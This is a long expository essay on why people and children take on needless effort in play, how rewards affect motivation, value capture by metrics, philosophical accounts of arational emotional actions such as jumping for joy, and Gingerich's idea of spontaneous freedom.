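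Ridge and Nguyen disagree about whether playfulness or striving play, in which a player takes up a goal for the sake of pursuing it, does people good. Ridge holds that games broaden a player's outlook only if she approaches them playfully, and that anxiety about losing can take away the safety this requires. Nguyen replies that a striving player's anxiety should end with the game, when she sets aside her desire to win and can calmly ask whether the struggle was worthwhile. She can do this even if she played for her health or because she reviews games for a living. He adds that following a script, such as a memorised chess opening, can be worth trying for its own sake.

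Ridge's kind of play is harder to model than chess because it has no inner function. The friends at the lake could create one by counting how often each stone bounces, but five minutes later they might be aiming at a floating branch instead. An observer could write down a new function whenever they changed their minds, but the list, like the weekly table of drinks, would not predict what they would do next. Children often move between play and games like this. Camp notes that their games tend to begin as spontaneous play and gradually acquire rules, and that children put as much energy into haggling over the rules as into playing.

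## Children's needless effort in play and what rewards do to it

Young children take on unnecessary obstacles. They go down slides backwards and cross the dining room without touching the floor. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, the psychologists Chu and Schulz (2023) ran three experiments at a children's museum in the United States to test whether young children do this only when they are playing, and whether they expect it of others.

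### Pencils, stickers and drawers

In the first experiment, 24 children aged three to six watched three short stories in which two characters had the same task. The experimenter explained that one character would do what they were supposed to do and the other would play. In one story, for example, one character picked up sticks from the ground while the other jumped for sticks in a tree. In another, one ran straight to a box and the other hopped towards it in a spiral. When asked who was playing, 14 children picked the inefficient character every time, and nine did so in two stories out of three. Chu and Schulz treat this result as only suggestive, because the children had to pick somebody, and jumping and hopping are more eye-catching than walking.

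The second experiment tested what children do themselves. In one room, a box of stickers lay at the centre of a spiral of tape and coloured dots on the floor. Another room had pencils in a cup on a low desk and more stuck to the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. Each of 38 children, aged four and five, went into both rooms. In one, they were helping the experimenter, who said she needed a pencil or some stickers. In the other, they were there to "play a game" of getting them. None of the children who were helping with the stickers followed the spiral or made the trip harder in any other way, but 12 of the 19 who were playing did. With the pencils, seven of 19 helpers also reached for those on the wall, so the difference between helping and playing was smaller and could have been due to chance.

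In the third experiment, children searched for a ball that was equally likely to be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve drawers on the other. In a second version, they looked for a button that played music, on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. It makes sense to try the smaller set first. The children first searched because they needed something, such as a ball to roll down a ramp, and then chose where to play hide-and-seek. Chu and Schulz ran the experiment twice and included three-year-olds the second time.

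| Share choosing the harder way | For a purpose | In play |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching, ages 4–5 (38 children) | 18% | 66% |
| Searching, ages 4–5, first run (40) | 23% | 60% |
| Searching, ages 4–5, second run (40) | 25% | 75% |
| Searching, age 3 (29) | 59% | 76% |

About three-quarters of the older children could say which search would be easier if they really wanted to find the object, including most of those who had just chosen the harder one. The three-year-olds did no better than chance on this question, so their choices are harder to interpret. They may not have noticed that twelve drawers take longer to search than one, or they may have been playing all along.

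A function that adds value for stickers and subtracts it for steps fits the children who were helping but not the ones who were playing. A function that adds value for steps doesn't fit the players either, because they didn't wander about. Of the 12 who took the long way to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral, and every child who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it. Chu and Schulz call this conditional rationality, meaning that the children set themselves an odd problem and then solved it efficiently. Hide-and-seek with one drawer ends at once, so a child who chooses twelve drawers resembles the striving player who prefers an evenly matched opponent.

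### Surprise and learning progress

The usual formal explanation is that the playing children gained information. Babies already seem to look for it. Eleven-month-olds who see a toy apparently pass through a solid wall tend to bang it, while those who see one apparently float tend to drop it. Babies in the first group lose interest in testing the toy if an adult reveals that the wall had a hole.

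Computer scientists have built artificial agents on this principle by giving them an intrinsic reward, which comes from exploring rather than completing a task. Some versions reward novelty, meaning situations the agent has seldom met. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original version rewarded surprise, measured by how wrong the agent's predictions were. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that he soon found a flaw in this version and proposed rewarding a fall in the errors instead. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later built an agent that sought situations where it expected such a fall, which researchers call learning progress.

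Suppose a child has a die and a toy with six buttons. Each button makes a different animal noise, and always makes the same one. She guesses the next number on the die and the next noise from the toy. At first she gets each wrong five times in six.

| Session | Wrong about the die | Wrong about the toy | Progress on the die | Progress on the toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | – | – |
| 2 | 83% | 50% | 0 | 33 points |
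| 3 | 83% | 17% | 0 | 33 points |
| 4 | 83% | 0% | 0 | 17 points |
| 5 | 83% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the child enjoys surprise, she will abandon the toy after the first session and keep rolling the die indefinitely. If she enjoys learning progress, she will ignore the die, play with the toy until she has mastered it, and then look for something else.

Researchers call the first outcome the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that keeps watching a television showing random channels. For *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues put such a television in a virtual maze and gave their surprise-seeking agents an action for changing the channel. The agents learned the maze far more slowly, although some eventually succeeded. People seem to do better. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) cites evidence that they track their learning progress as they explore, and other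 researchers have found something similar in four-year-olds.

Chu and Schulz accept that much exploratory play is a search for information but doubt that this explains the arbitrary problems children set themselves. Jumping for a pencil may exercise a useful skill, but it is less clear what a child learns by blowing peas off a plate or crawling under a sheet when she has been able to blow and crawl for years. The gap between effort and useful skill widens as play becomes more elaborate, as when adults play Go.

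The researchers suggest that such play benefits thinking rather than learning. Someone who invents a problem must think of ways to solve it, and may reach ideas she would never have found by looking for information directly. The researchers also suspect that children enjoy changing the rewards of a task as well as the effort it takes. They predict, but haven't tested, that a child would run faster for thirty meaningless "balloop points" than for a part needed to mend a toy. They admit that all this is speculative. Their experiments measured which way the children went, not what the children learned or enjoyed.

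The neuroscientist Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, thinks a formal model can explain the results. Jumping and following a spiral have less predictable results than walking, so they tell a child how good she is at them. In his model, people pick goals by expected prediction error, which is roughly how much better they will do than they currently estimate:

U = V − V̂.

V is the reward a person can actually expect from pursuing a goal, V̂ is her own estimate of it, and U is V − V̂. Suppose that reaching a pencil counts as 1, and that a child gives herself a 30 per cent chance of reaching one high on the wall when her real chance is 70 per cent. U for that pencil is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. U is 0 for a pencil in the cup, which she knows she can reach (1 − 1), and for one on the ceiling, which she knows she can't (0 − 0). She therefore jumps for the pencil on the wall until she knows how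 well she can do it, and then moves on. She can't know the 70 per cent beforehand, or she would already have raised her estimate, so she needs some other way to tell which goals will turn out better than she expects.

Gershman's model has one level for choosing a goal and another for pursuing it, like the chess player's outer and inner functions. He points out that the two levels could be combined into one by adding enough detail to the description of each state. He prefers two because an agent that has chosen its goal has much less to consider.

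The model predicts that a goal loses its attraction once a child has mastered it. But six children in the sticker room went round the spiral twice, and another went round five times, at one point putting the stickers back in the box before setting off again. Perhaps she was still discovering how well she could do it, or had set herself the new goal of five laps. The model fits either explanation unless it specifies in advance which goals a child will consider. Gershman leaves it to future experiments to test whether the model can quantitatively predict which goals people choose.

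### Graeber on animals at play

In all these explanations, play is good for something, even if only for producing new ideas. The anthropologist David Graeber objected to the whole approach. In *What's the Point If We Can't Have Fun?* (2014), he recalls how he and a friend spent half an hour by a mountain lake watching an inchworm. It dangled from the top of a grass stalk, twisted in every direction, leapt to the next stalk and did the same, travelling in a large circle and using what must have been a great deal of energy.

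Graeber complains, in a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *All Animals Play*, that scientists rarely count an account of animal behaviour as scientific unless it treats the animal as weighing means and ends, as if it were doing business. Researchers who do study play feel obliged to prove that it helps animals survive or reproduce. His essay in The Baffler mentions reports of play in frogs, minnows, salamanders and fiddler crabs, and even of ants staging mock wars. Instead of explaining play by its usefulness, Graeber proposed that some principle of play exists at every level of physical reality. MPR News' *Could playfulness be embedded in the universe?* (2014) quotes part of his reasoning, which is that if minds are only complex arrangements of processes that occur everywhere in nature, something a little like experience should occur everywhere too.

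An evolutionary biologist can reply that Graeber confuses an animal's motive with the reason its species has that motive. People eat because they are hungry or the food is good, and hardly ever to pass on their genes, although appetite helped our ancestors do so. Likewise, a puppy may wrestle purely for fun, and so be playing in Schlick's sense, even if puppies that enjoyed wrestling grew into dogs that were better at fighting or getting along.

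Evolution doesn't require every kind of play to be useful, either. Chu and Schulz list some accounts on which play builds motor skills or social bonds, and others on which it is a spandrel, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for a by-product of traits that evolved for other reasons. Dolphins that catch fish by blowing nets of bubbles may keep blowing bubbles when there are no fish because animals tend to repeat what has worked. Graeber is right that nobody should assume a hidden benefit in every case, though the inchworm may only have been feeling for its next foothold. A play principle that applies to everything also doesn't explain why some animals play more than others, or why they play more when young.

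### A promised award for drawing

In 1973 the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested whether a reward makes children more interested in play they already enjoy. At a nursery school in California, they picked 51 children, aged three to five, who liked drawing with felt-tip pens, and divided them at random into three groups. They showed the first group a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon, and promised it to any child who would draw for a visitor. The second group drew and received the certificate as a surprise. The third group drew and received nothing.

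A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out in the classroom, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how long each child used them. Children who had worked for the certificate spent 8.6 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with 16.7 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18.1 per cent for those who had received a certificate as a surprise. Drawing in order to get the certificate had therefore put children off, rather than the certificate itself. Judges who did not know which group had drawn each picture also rated the promised group's pictures for the visitor as worse.

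Lepper and his colleagues thought the children had inferred their motives from their own behaviour. On this explanation, known as overjustification, a child who remembers drawing for a prize concludes that she draws for prizes.

Over the following decades, psychologists ran many more experiments of this kind but disagreed about what they showed. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of 96 of them and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce people's interest in an activity. They found that praise increased it. The main exception was a tangible reward promised in advance simply for taking part, which reduced interest, but they considered the reduction too small to worry teachers.

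Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan answered in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They objected that Cameron and Pierce had averaged results from dull and interesting tasks, since rewards can't reduce interest that people never had. For interesting tasks, they found that tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on them by 0.34 standard deviations on average, while praise increased it by 0.33. Promised rewards reduced this time whether people had to take part, finish or do well to earn them, and the reduction was larger for children than for college students. Unexpected rewards had no such effect.

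In a further analysis in 2001, Cameron and Pierce, joined by Katherine Banko, separated dull tasks from interesting ones. They still called the general harmfulness of rewards a myth, and found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. But they agreed that a tangible reward could reduce interest in an enjoyable task when it was promised beforehand and only loosely tied to how well people did. A certificate for any child who draws a picture is such a reward. The two camps therefore hardly differ about the nursery school, but they disagree about how far the effect extends, particularly to rewards for doing something well.

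### Rewards as bad news

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, derive this finding from utility theory, although it may seem to conflict with the theory's treatment of a reward as one more reason to act. They argue that a person who offers a reward often knows something about the task, and that the offer reveals it.

In their model, a child does a task if

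θ(V + b) ≥ ĉ,

where θ is his chance of success, V is what success is worth to him, b is the bonus he has been promised, and ĉ is his estimate of how unpleasant the task will be. A bonus makes the left side larger. But a child who suspects that adults pay for unpleasant tasks will also raise his estimate on the right.

For example, a parent gives her son a book that is equally likely to be fun or dull. Finishing it is worth 4 to him, and the effort of reading it subtracts 2 if it is fun and 6 if it is dull. The parent has read the book and gains 10 if he reads it. His only information about the book is the opinion of a friend, who recommends 80 per cent of fun books and 30 per cent of dull ones. He always finishes a book once he starts it, so θ is 1.

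Suppose the parent offers 2 for every dull book and nothing for a fun one. Her son will realise that an unpaid book must be fun and will always read it, so she could stop paying for dull books and he would read those too. But if she never pays, he will refuse any book that his friend did not recommend, and it will be worth paying for the dull ones again. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing, she pays for five dull books in seven. When she offers no money for a book his friend did not recommend, he considers it equally likely to be fun or dull, and reads it five times in seven.

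The bonus has only a weak effect in this equilibrium, raising the chance that he reads a dull book from 80 to 100 per cent. He also learns from the offer that the book is dull, so he will not read another like it unless she pays him again. If he had learned nothing from the offer, a bonus of 1.2 would have persuaded him to read even a book his friend did not recommend. She has to pay 2 because he can tell from the offer that the book is dull.

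By the same reasoning, a negative reward can make a task attractive. Bénabou and Tirole quote Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, in which Tom has to whitewash a fence and gets other boys to pay him for a turn. They suggest that the boys infer from the charge that Tom thinks the job is a treat. Similarly, support for a nuclear waste store halved among residents of some Swiss cantons when public compensation was offered, perhaps because people took the money as a sign of danger.

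Rewards discourage people in this model only if two conditions hold. The person offering the reward must know something that the recipient doesn't, and must be more inclined to offer it when the task is unattractive or the recipient is less able. If either condition fails, a reward need not do any harm. A manager who hands over a difficult decision may even increase an employee's interest, since the manager would not have trusted someone who seemed incompetent.

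The model also accounts for the surprise certificate, because an adult who hadn't needed to promise one can't have thought drawing was a chore. But the first condition is doubtful at the nursery school, since the children had used the pens before and presumably knew better than any visitor how much they liked them. They may still have assumed that the adults knew something, or overjustification may explain the result better. The two explanations make different predictions about a child who is certain that she loves drawing. According to the model, no promise can change her mind, while on Lepper's view she may still come to think of herself as someone who draws for prizes.

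Bénabou and Tirole also mention other psychologists' suggestion that a reward may shift attention from the activity to getting the reward. People paid to solve problems tend to pick easier ones. Such a shift would matter a good deal for play, since a child who wants only the sticker has no reason to follow the spiral. Bénabou and Tirole doubt that this shift can explain why people later report less interest in the task.

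### Value capture

For adults, promised awards take the form of scores. Nguyen (2024) begins *Value Capture* with a relative who took a long holiday in Europe with two old friends, John and Shelley. She had looked forward to museums, operas and slow dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps. They also cancelled dinners when they were behind on the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than their friend's company.

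He calls this value capture. A person starts with rich and subtle values, enters a social setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and lets the simple version take over her reasoning. Nguyen's other examples include likes on Twitter, citation rates, school rankings and grade point averages. In an interview about his later book, *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*, which Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes, he extends the idea to people whose values are still becoming rich and subtle. For example, a student may care about grades before she finds out what she likes about history.

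The nursery-school children lost interest in drawing, but John and Shelley presumably walked more than ever. They had become more motivated, but toward a narrower goal. Unlike the players who sweep their green tokens into a plastic bag when the game ends, they faced a new step count every morning. A function that valued only steps would have predicted their holiday very well, and probably better than any function could have before they bought the Fitbits. Success at fitting and predicting someone's choices is therefore no sign that a model has captured what was worth wanting.

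Nguyen thinks that a captured person gives up part of her self-government. People normally adjust their values in light of their experience. Someone who discovers that she walks best with company, or when she stops to look at things, can change what she means by a good walk. If she judges her walks by step count instead, she has taken her values "off the rack", and they no longer change with what she learns.

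Nguyen grants that simple measures win because they are clear, so a person can easily reason with them and defend her choices to other people. A vague value also leaves more room for self-deception. Someone who means to be active may believe she walks a lot until a step counter shows that she spent the day on the sofa. Between strangers, a number can be fairer than a judgement that nobody else can check, as when an anonymous exam protects a pupil whose teacher dislikes her. People can have these benefits without treating the number as the value itself. John and Shelley, for example, could have worn their Fitbits to the opera and accepted a low step count that day.

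A measure can even turn work into play, as it did for Rico Medellin, who raced against a stopwatch on the assembly line, though the race was his own idea. Csikszentmihalyi reports that Medellin knew his times would soon stop improving and was already taking evening classes in electronics so he could move on to a more complicated job.

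## Jumping for joy and other actions done for no reason

Rico Medellin wanted to beat his record, and the children who followed the spiral wanted the stickers at its centre, at least until the game ended. Someone who jumps for joy doesn't seem to want anything of that sort. Suppose a woman in her kitchen opens a letter offering her a job she had badly wanted, and jumps. She isn't exercising or reaching for a high shelf, and nobody is there to see her. If a friend later asked why she had jumped, she would probably say that she was happy. That seems a good explanation, but it doesn't include a purpose.

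### Desires, beliefs and utilities

Philosophers usually explain an intentional action by a desire and a belief. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, give the example of a man who moves his finger against a light switch because he wants to light the room and believes that moving his finger will do so. This account is often called Humean, after David Hume, and its best-known modern defender was Donald Davidson.

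Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, sets out Davidson's version more exactly. A person does something intentionally if and only if she has a favourable attitude to actions with a certain feature, she believes her action has this feature, and the attitude and belief together cause the action in the right way. The words "in the right way" exclude accidents, such as when a waiter's wish to drop a tray might make him so nervous that he drops it.

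Expected utility theory has a similar structure, with utilities in place of desires and probabilities in place of beliefs. On the mentalistic interpretation, both are real states of mind, so someone who uses the theory to explain why the man pressed the switch is giving a belief–desire explanation with numbers. An economist who treats utility as a summary of choices doesn't claim to describe states of mind. If some intentional actions don't come from a desire and a suitable belief, a utility function might still fit and predict them, but it could not explain them by the agent's beliefs and desires.

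### Hursthouse's arational actions

In "Arational Actions" (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse argued that there are many such actions. People rumple a child's hair out of love, throw a tin opener out of the window because it won't work, and cover their faces in shame when they are already in the dark. A woman gouges holes in a photograph of someone she hates. A widower rolls around in his dead wife's clothes. Hursthouse called an action arational if it meets three conditions:

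- The person acts intentionally.
- She does not act for a reason, in the sense of believing that the action will serve some end she has.
- She would not have acted in this way if she had not been in the grip of an emotion.

Hursthouse did not claim that every action of these kinds is done for no reason. A father may rumple his son's hair to show the boy that he loves him, and the standard account then explains his action well.

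Hursthouse accepted that people who act this way have a desire, but thought that they lack a belief that would connect it to the action. Someone who tears up a photograph of a rival might want to hurt the rival. To explain the tearing by that desire, we would have to add that the person believes the photograph is the rival. Bloom (2010), in *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, quotes her verdict that the belief "has to be something absurd". Speaks describes a man who kicks a broken refrigerator. He wants it to work, but he doesn't believe that kicking will mend it. The woman in the kitchen wanted the job, but that desire would explain her jumping only if she believed that jumping made the offer more secure.

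Hursthouse also considered two less absurd pairs of desire and belief. The woman might want to express her joy and believe that jumping will express it, or want pleasure and believe that jumping will bring it. Hursthouse rejected both, and Scarantino and Nielsen agree, because people often do such things without any separate desire to express themselves or any thought of pleasure. Hursthouse concluded that an action can be intentional without being done for a reason.

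One objection to her view is that the actions aren't intentional. Bloom, then an undergraduate, argued that a person who has not yet identified her emotion reacts much as she would by reflex, and that once she has identified it, she acts to express it. This doesn't seem true of the woman in the kitchen, who knows that she is happy and may have no interest in expressing it. Her jumping isn't a reflex either, since she would stop if she remembered that the baby was asleep upstairs. Bennett (2016), in *Expressive Actions*, adds that people learn many of these behaviors. Men and women, for example, learn to show joy differently.

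### Wanting to jump

Michael Smith replied that Hursthouse had overlooked the most obvious pair of desire and belief. The woman wanted to jump, and she believed she could jump by doing just what she was doing. She need not have wanted anything beyond the jump itself.

Smith admitted that this is "distinctly unsatisfying", because it leaves us wondering why she wanted to jump. He added that she was in the grip of joy, which disposes people to want and do all sorts of things. On his view, joy explains her desire, while the desire and belief make the jump an action rather than something that happened to her.

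But a pair like this can be given for anything a person does on purpose. It fits jumping for joy as the weekly table fitted the tea and coffee, by adding an entry for the act afterwards, and joy explains the rest. Kovach and De Lancey (2005) objected that if joy by definition disposes people to do such things, we can explain the jump by joy alone, without the pair.

Peter Goldie asked which desires an emotion makes sense of. In his example, Jane hates Joan and scratches out the eyes in a photograph of her. Goldie called a desire to scratch out Joan's real eyes "primitively intelligible", meaning that nothing explains it except the hatred it belongs to, but he didn't think this was true of a desire to scratch a photograph. He suggested that Jane wishes she could attack Joan, imagines doing it, and acts out the wish on the photograph because civilised people don't attack their rivals. Scarantino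 and Nielsen point out that Jane could imagine the attack and do nothing. To explain why she scratches the photograph, Goldie seems to need a further desire to scratch it, which is the kind of desire Smith proposed.

The wish doesn't help explain jumping for joy, because the woman isn't holding back from anything that jumping could replace. Goldie treated jumping for joy as a borderline case between expressions of emotion that are actions and those that are not. He also conceded that when someone kicks a table in anger, an explanation like Hursthouse's is probably right. If we say instead that a desire to jump is primitively intelligible in the light of joy, we are saying that joyful people want to jump, which may be true but adds little to what Hursthouse had already said.

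### Feelings and action tendencies

Sabine Döring gave up the belief–desire pair and explained such actions by how emotions feel. On her account, an emotion represents something as good or bad, and the feeling that comes with it moves the person to act. Fear represents a threat and so provides an end, which is to avoid it. Grief represents a loss that nobody can undo, so it provides no end, but the feeling still moves the widower to act. Joy at a job offer also provides no end, since the woman already has what she wanted.

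Scarantino and Nielsen object that many feelings don't move anyone to do anything. Someone can feel the breeze from a ceiling fan in her hair and sit there. Döring doesn't explain what makes emotional feelings different, so in their view she has replaced one unexplained explainer, the emotion, with another, the feeling. It is also unclear why the feeling of joy should make the woman jump rather than sit down and smile.

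Their case against the Humeans relies on comparing each emotional person with an imaginary one who does the same thing without the emotion. Suppose a widower rolls around in his dead wife's clothes because he has a fetish for them, and feels no grief. He has the same desire as the grieving widower and the same belief about how to satisfy it, so that desire and belief can't explain what makes the grieving man's action emotional. The woman in the kitchen can likewise be compared with an athlete who jumps up and down to warm up. Both want to jump and believe they can, but the athlete counts her jumps and avoids the lamp, which the woman may well hit.

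Smith had already granted that the belief-desire pair leaves something out, and he could add joy to the woman's case but not the athlete's. Scarantino and Nielsen therefore argue that the pair is also misleading. They borrow the example of a man who shoots a vicious dog that has attacked his daughter and keeps shooting long after it is dead. If he were acting on a desire to kill the dog, he would stop. A Humean could reply that he wants to keep shooting, or that emotional desires are unusually strong and unresponsive to evidence. Scarantino and Nielsen call such replies ad hoc, because the theory becomes trivial at best and unfalsifiable at worst if its defenders can adjust desires to fit whatever emotional people do.

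On their own theory, an emotion is a tendency to pursue a certain goal ahead of others. Fear has the goal of avoiding something dangerous, and anger that of removing someone or something that is in the way. The emotion supplies the goal automatically. The person then works out whether and how to pursue it, but with less time and attention than usual. Most of Hursthouse's examples look different on this theory:

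| Action | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Rumpling someone's hair out of love | It achieves the goal of love directly, by bringing the two people close. |
| Scratching out the eyes in a rival's photograph | The person can't or won't attack the rival, so she attacks a symbol. |
| Kicking a door after an upsetting call from the boss | The boss is out of reach, so the anger comes out in an unrelated act. |
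| Jumping for joy | It shows other people that the person is ready to engage with them. |

They compare kicking the door to a male stickleback (a small fish) fanning water through his nest when a female doesn't respond to him.

Scarantino and Nielsen's account of jumping for joy suits a crowd at a football match. They think joy makes people ready to engage with whatever is around them, and that jumping draws others in. But the woman in the kitchen has nobody to draw in. They could say of her, as they do of the person who covers her face in the dark, that an urgent tendency may continue where it can do no good, because an emotional person takes in only part of her situation. That is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to test, since they can treat a jump in company as a signal and a jump alone as a signal that misfired. Their own account seems to have some of the flexibility they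 criticise in the Humeans.

### Doing justice to good news

Bennett thinks that the woman does have a reason, though her jump isn't a means to anything else. His main example is his grandfather's funeral, where he and his brothers had to decide whether to carry the coffin or leave it to the funeral director's staff. Custom and their mother's unspoken wishes both counted in favour of carrying it. But Bennett thinks neither captures the thought that carrying the coffin was a fitting way to honour their grandfather. It was the last thing anyone could do for him, and it seemed wrong to leave it to people they were paying. The brothers wanted to do justice to their loss, and doing so was not a means to anything else.

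Bennett also applies this to spontaneous actions. People associate "up" with power, activity and open possibility, and "down" with resignation. Jumping for joy therefore gives outward form to a person's sense that things are going exceptionally well, as slumping does to dejection. Unlike the appeal to feeling, this account explains why joy makes people jump rather than slump. It also covers someone who jumps alone in a kitchen, because a person can mark an occasion without an audience.

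The obvious difference between the two cases is that the brothers thought about what to do and the woman didn't. Bennett replies that people do many habitual things for reasons without deliberating. In *The Problem of Expressive Action* (Bennett, 2021) he adds that we can often see an expressive act from the agent's point of view. When Achilles drags Hector's body round the walls of Troy in grief for Patroclus, we are horrified but can understand why it seemed to him the thing to do. Our understanding would be strange if grief had simply overpowered him.

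Bennett has shown that jumping suits joy, but it is harder to show that the woman jumped because it suits joy. Very young children also jump when they are delighted, and it seems doubtful that they are trying to do justice to anything. Bennett doesn't claim that his account covers every emotional action, and he excludes acts done out of fear.

Salomone-Sehr (2024), in *Emotions and (Allegedly) Arational Actions*, looks for a more ordinary reason. His example is someone who leaps up out of joy to reach for leaves on a tree. He argues that expressing our emotions is usually good for us, and cites evidence that habitually repressing them is unhealthy. He thinks people often have an inkling of this benefit as they act, and that a person can act for a reason without being fully aware of it. In an example from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, a student named Emily drops out of a chemistry programme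 because she is bored and restless, though she still believes she ought to finish. Her misery was a good reason to leave, and she seems to have responded to it. Salomone-Sehr concludes that a joyful leap is rational, and not puzzling, if the person leaps partly because he has an inkling that it is good for him.

Hursthouse could accept this conditional claim, since she allowed that some actions of these kinds are done for reasons. The dispute is about how often the inkling makes a difference. One test is whether the woman would still have jumped if she had thought it would do her no good. She very likely would have, as long as she didn't think it would do any harm. Evidence that repression is unhealthy doesn't settle the dispute, because people can benefit from an action without doing it for that benefit.

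### A higher utility while joy lasts

A decision theorist might set this debate aside and give jumping a higher utility while the woman is joyful. If standing still is worth 0, the effort of jumping subtracts 1, and joy adds 3, then jumping is worth 2 when she is joyful and −1 when she is not. Waking the baby subtracts another 4, so a joyful jump that wakes the baby is worth −2.

This function fits what she does and predicts more than the weekly table did. It predicts that she will jump when she hears good news, unless the baby is asleep. If the bonus shrinks as her joy wears off, it also predicts that she will stop once the bonus falls below 1. The function relies on redescription, because it treats jumping while joyful and jumping while calm as different outcomes, but the distinction is sensible.

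It does less well at predicting what she will do before she hears the news. Suppose the employer will telephone with the decision and she thinks good and bad news equally likely. She can take the call in her parked car or get home first and take it in the kitchen. Good news would make her just as happy in either place, but she can't jump in the car. The kitchen is therefore worth ½ × 2 = 1 more to her than the car, and she should be willing to hurry home through the rain if the disutility of doing so is less than 1. Few people would. People do go to some trouble to feel joy, and a football fan may prefer to stand partly so she can jump about with her friends. But hardly anyone who expects to be happy makes sure there will be room to jump.

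The problem is clearer with anger. Suppose the function assigns −5 to kicking a door, because of the bruises and repairs, and adds 7 if the man kicking it is angry. Kicking the door while angry is then worth 2. If he expects an infuriating phone call, the function implies that he should take it near a door he can kick, but a sensible man would rather not have one nearby.

The theorist can fix this by letting the utility depend on the person's emotion when she chooses rather than her emotion when she jumps. While the woman is calm, she gives no weight to the bonus, even when she thinks about being joyful later. The function no longer implies that she will hurry home, and it still predicts that she will jump if she happens to be in the kitchen. It also correctly predicts that the man will avoid the door. But it now implies that the woman would give up a little to take the call in the car and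 avoid the effort of jumping, which is no more plausible than hurrying home. The theorist can remove this implication by setting the effort at 0, but that is another number chosen to suit the case.

This version also means that no single ranking describes the woman over time. It resembles a solution by the philosopher Christine Tappolet, which Salomone-Sehr reports. Tappolet thinks that leaping for leaves looks good from a joyful point of view but not from a calm one, so the person ends up disowning the reason he acted on. The chess player also had two functions, but her outer function gave her a reason to adopt the inner one. The woman's second function came with the good news, and she didn't adopt it for the sake of anything.

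Neither version explains why joy makes her jump. The bonus represents how strong the urge is, and would be the same number if joy made people whistle. If we treat the bonus as something she hopes to gain, we are explaining the jump by a desire for pleasure, which Hursthouse rejected. The function also fails as a guide to action. If a woman jumped because she had calculated that jumping was worth 2, she would be jumping for a reason, so her action would not be arational by Hursthouse's definition.

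## An unplanned walk and the value of not having settled what to do

Peter Walsh, in Virginia Woolf's novel *Mrs Dalloway* (1925), has had no good news, unlike the woman who jumped in the kitchen. He has come to London after years in India to arrange a divorce so he can marry Daisy Simmons. He is standing in Trafalgar Square at half past eleven on a June morning, and only one person knows he is in the city. The divorce suddenly seems "all moonshine". He feels as though endless avenues have opened before him and he might wander down any of them. He hasn't felt so young for years, and thinks he has escaped, if only for an hour or so, from being precisely what he was.

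In *Spontaneous Freedom*, Gingerich (2022) bases an account of freedom on this scene. Spontaneous freedom is what people have in mind when they sing about the open road or say they feel as free as a bird. He thinks moral philosophers have overlooked it in favour of the freedom that makes people responsible for their actions and the freedom a legitimate state must respect.

### What makes the walk spontaneous

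On Gingerich's account, Peter's experience has four central features:

- Openness: Peter doesn't know where he will go, and he feels that no plan or earlier decision has settled it. His larger plans remain in place, and he may see to the divorce later.
- Nonalienation: he feels that the walk is his own. He need not have examined his desires and approved of them, as long as he doesn't feel in the grip of something alien.
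- Nonobligatoriness: he doesn't think that the law, morality or other people require him to do what he is doing. A lunch appointment would probably spoil the feeling.
- Intentionality: his feeling is about something, namely his walk and how it came about, so it can be accurate or mistaken.

Peter is spontaneously free only if the feeling is accurate. Suppose an evil genius had arranged for Peter to fall in love with Daisy, travel to London and take exactly this stroll. Peter would feel the same, but he would not be spontaneously free, and he would probably be dismayed to find out. Gingerich considers all these conditions necessary but doesn't claim that together they are sufficient.

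Habits can be unplanned too. When Gingerich makes coffee in the morning, he grinds the beans and pours the water without thinking about his movements. He has no attitude about whether earlier decisions settled what he is doing, though if he thought about it, he might trace the coffee back to the day he bought a grinder. Peter, by contrast, feels that nothing has settled his walk. Because the difference lies in their attitudes, a record of one morning's movements would not show whether a person was acting spontaneously or from habit.

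Spontaneous people can still think. Peter comments continually on his own experience, but he doesn't list his options and their utilities, which Gingerich says would be incompatible with spontaneous freedom. How much thought is too much depends on the decision. Someone who leaves her job, moves to New Zealand and starts a band after an hour's thought is being spontaneous, while someone who thinks for an hour before taking a Saturday walk is not. Gingerich also suspects that people with only two options will feel pressure to evaluate them. Having more options may help, but the number of options does not measure spontaneity, since choosing from a long shelf of breakfast cereals is weakly spontaneous at most.

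### Art, novelty and the fear of death

Gingerich argues that spontaneous freedom is valuable for more than the pleasure it gives, and his first argument concerns art. Immanuel Kant thought that beautiful art had to be original and could not be made by following a rule that others could learn. In his doctoral dissertation, *Freedom’s Spontaneity*, Gingerich (2018) takes up Kant's contrast between Newton and Homer. Newton could show others every step from elementary geometry to his discoveries, but Homer could not have explained how his ideas came together. An artist who believes she is carrying out a plan is either mistaken or working as Newton did, so she can't be making art of Kant's kind. This argument depends on Kant's view of beauty. A composer may plan a fugue bar by bar and write a good one, and in the later article Gingerich claims only that spontaneity is one important way for art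 to be creative.

Gingerich's second argument is that unplanned action shows people that their past doesn't confine them. In 1947 William Cimillo, who had driven the same bus route through the Bronx for seventeen years, turned south instead of north and kept going. He saw the White House for the first time and went for a midnight swim in Florida. The police arrested him and prosecutors charged him with grand larceny, but the public took his side. The bus company gave him his job back, and hundreds of people queued for his first trip. People don't usually share a stranger's pleasure in a planned holiday, but Gingerich thinks Cimillo's trip made the public feel that their own lives might also take a new direction.

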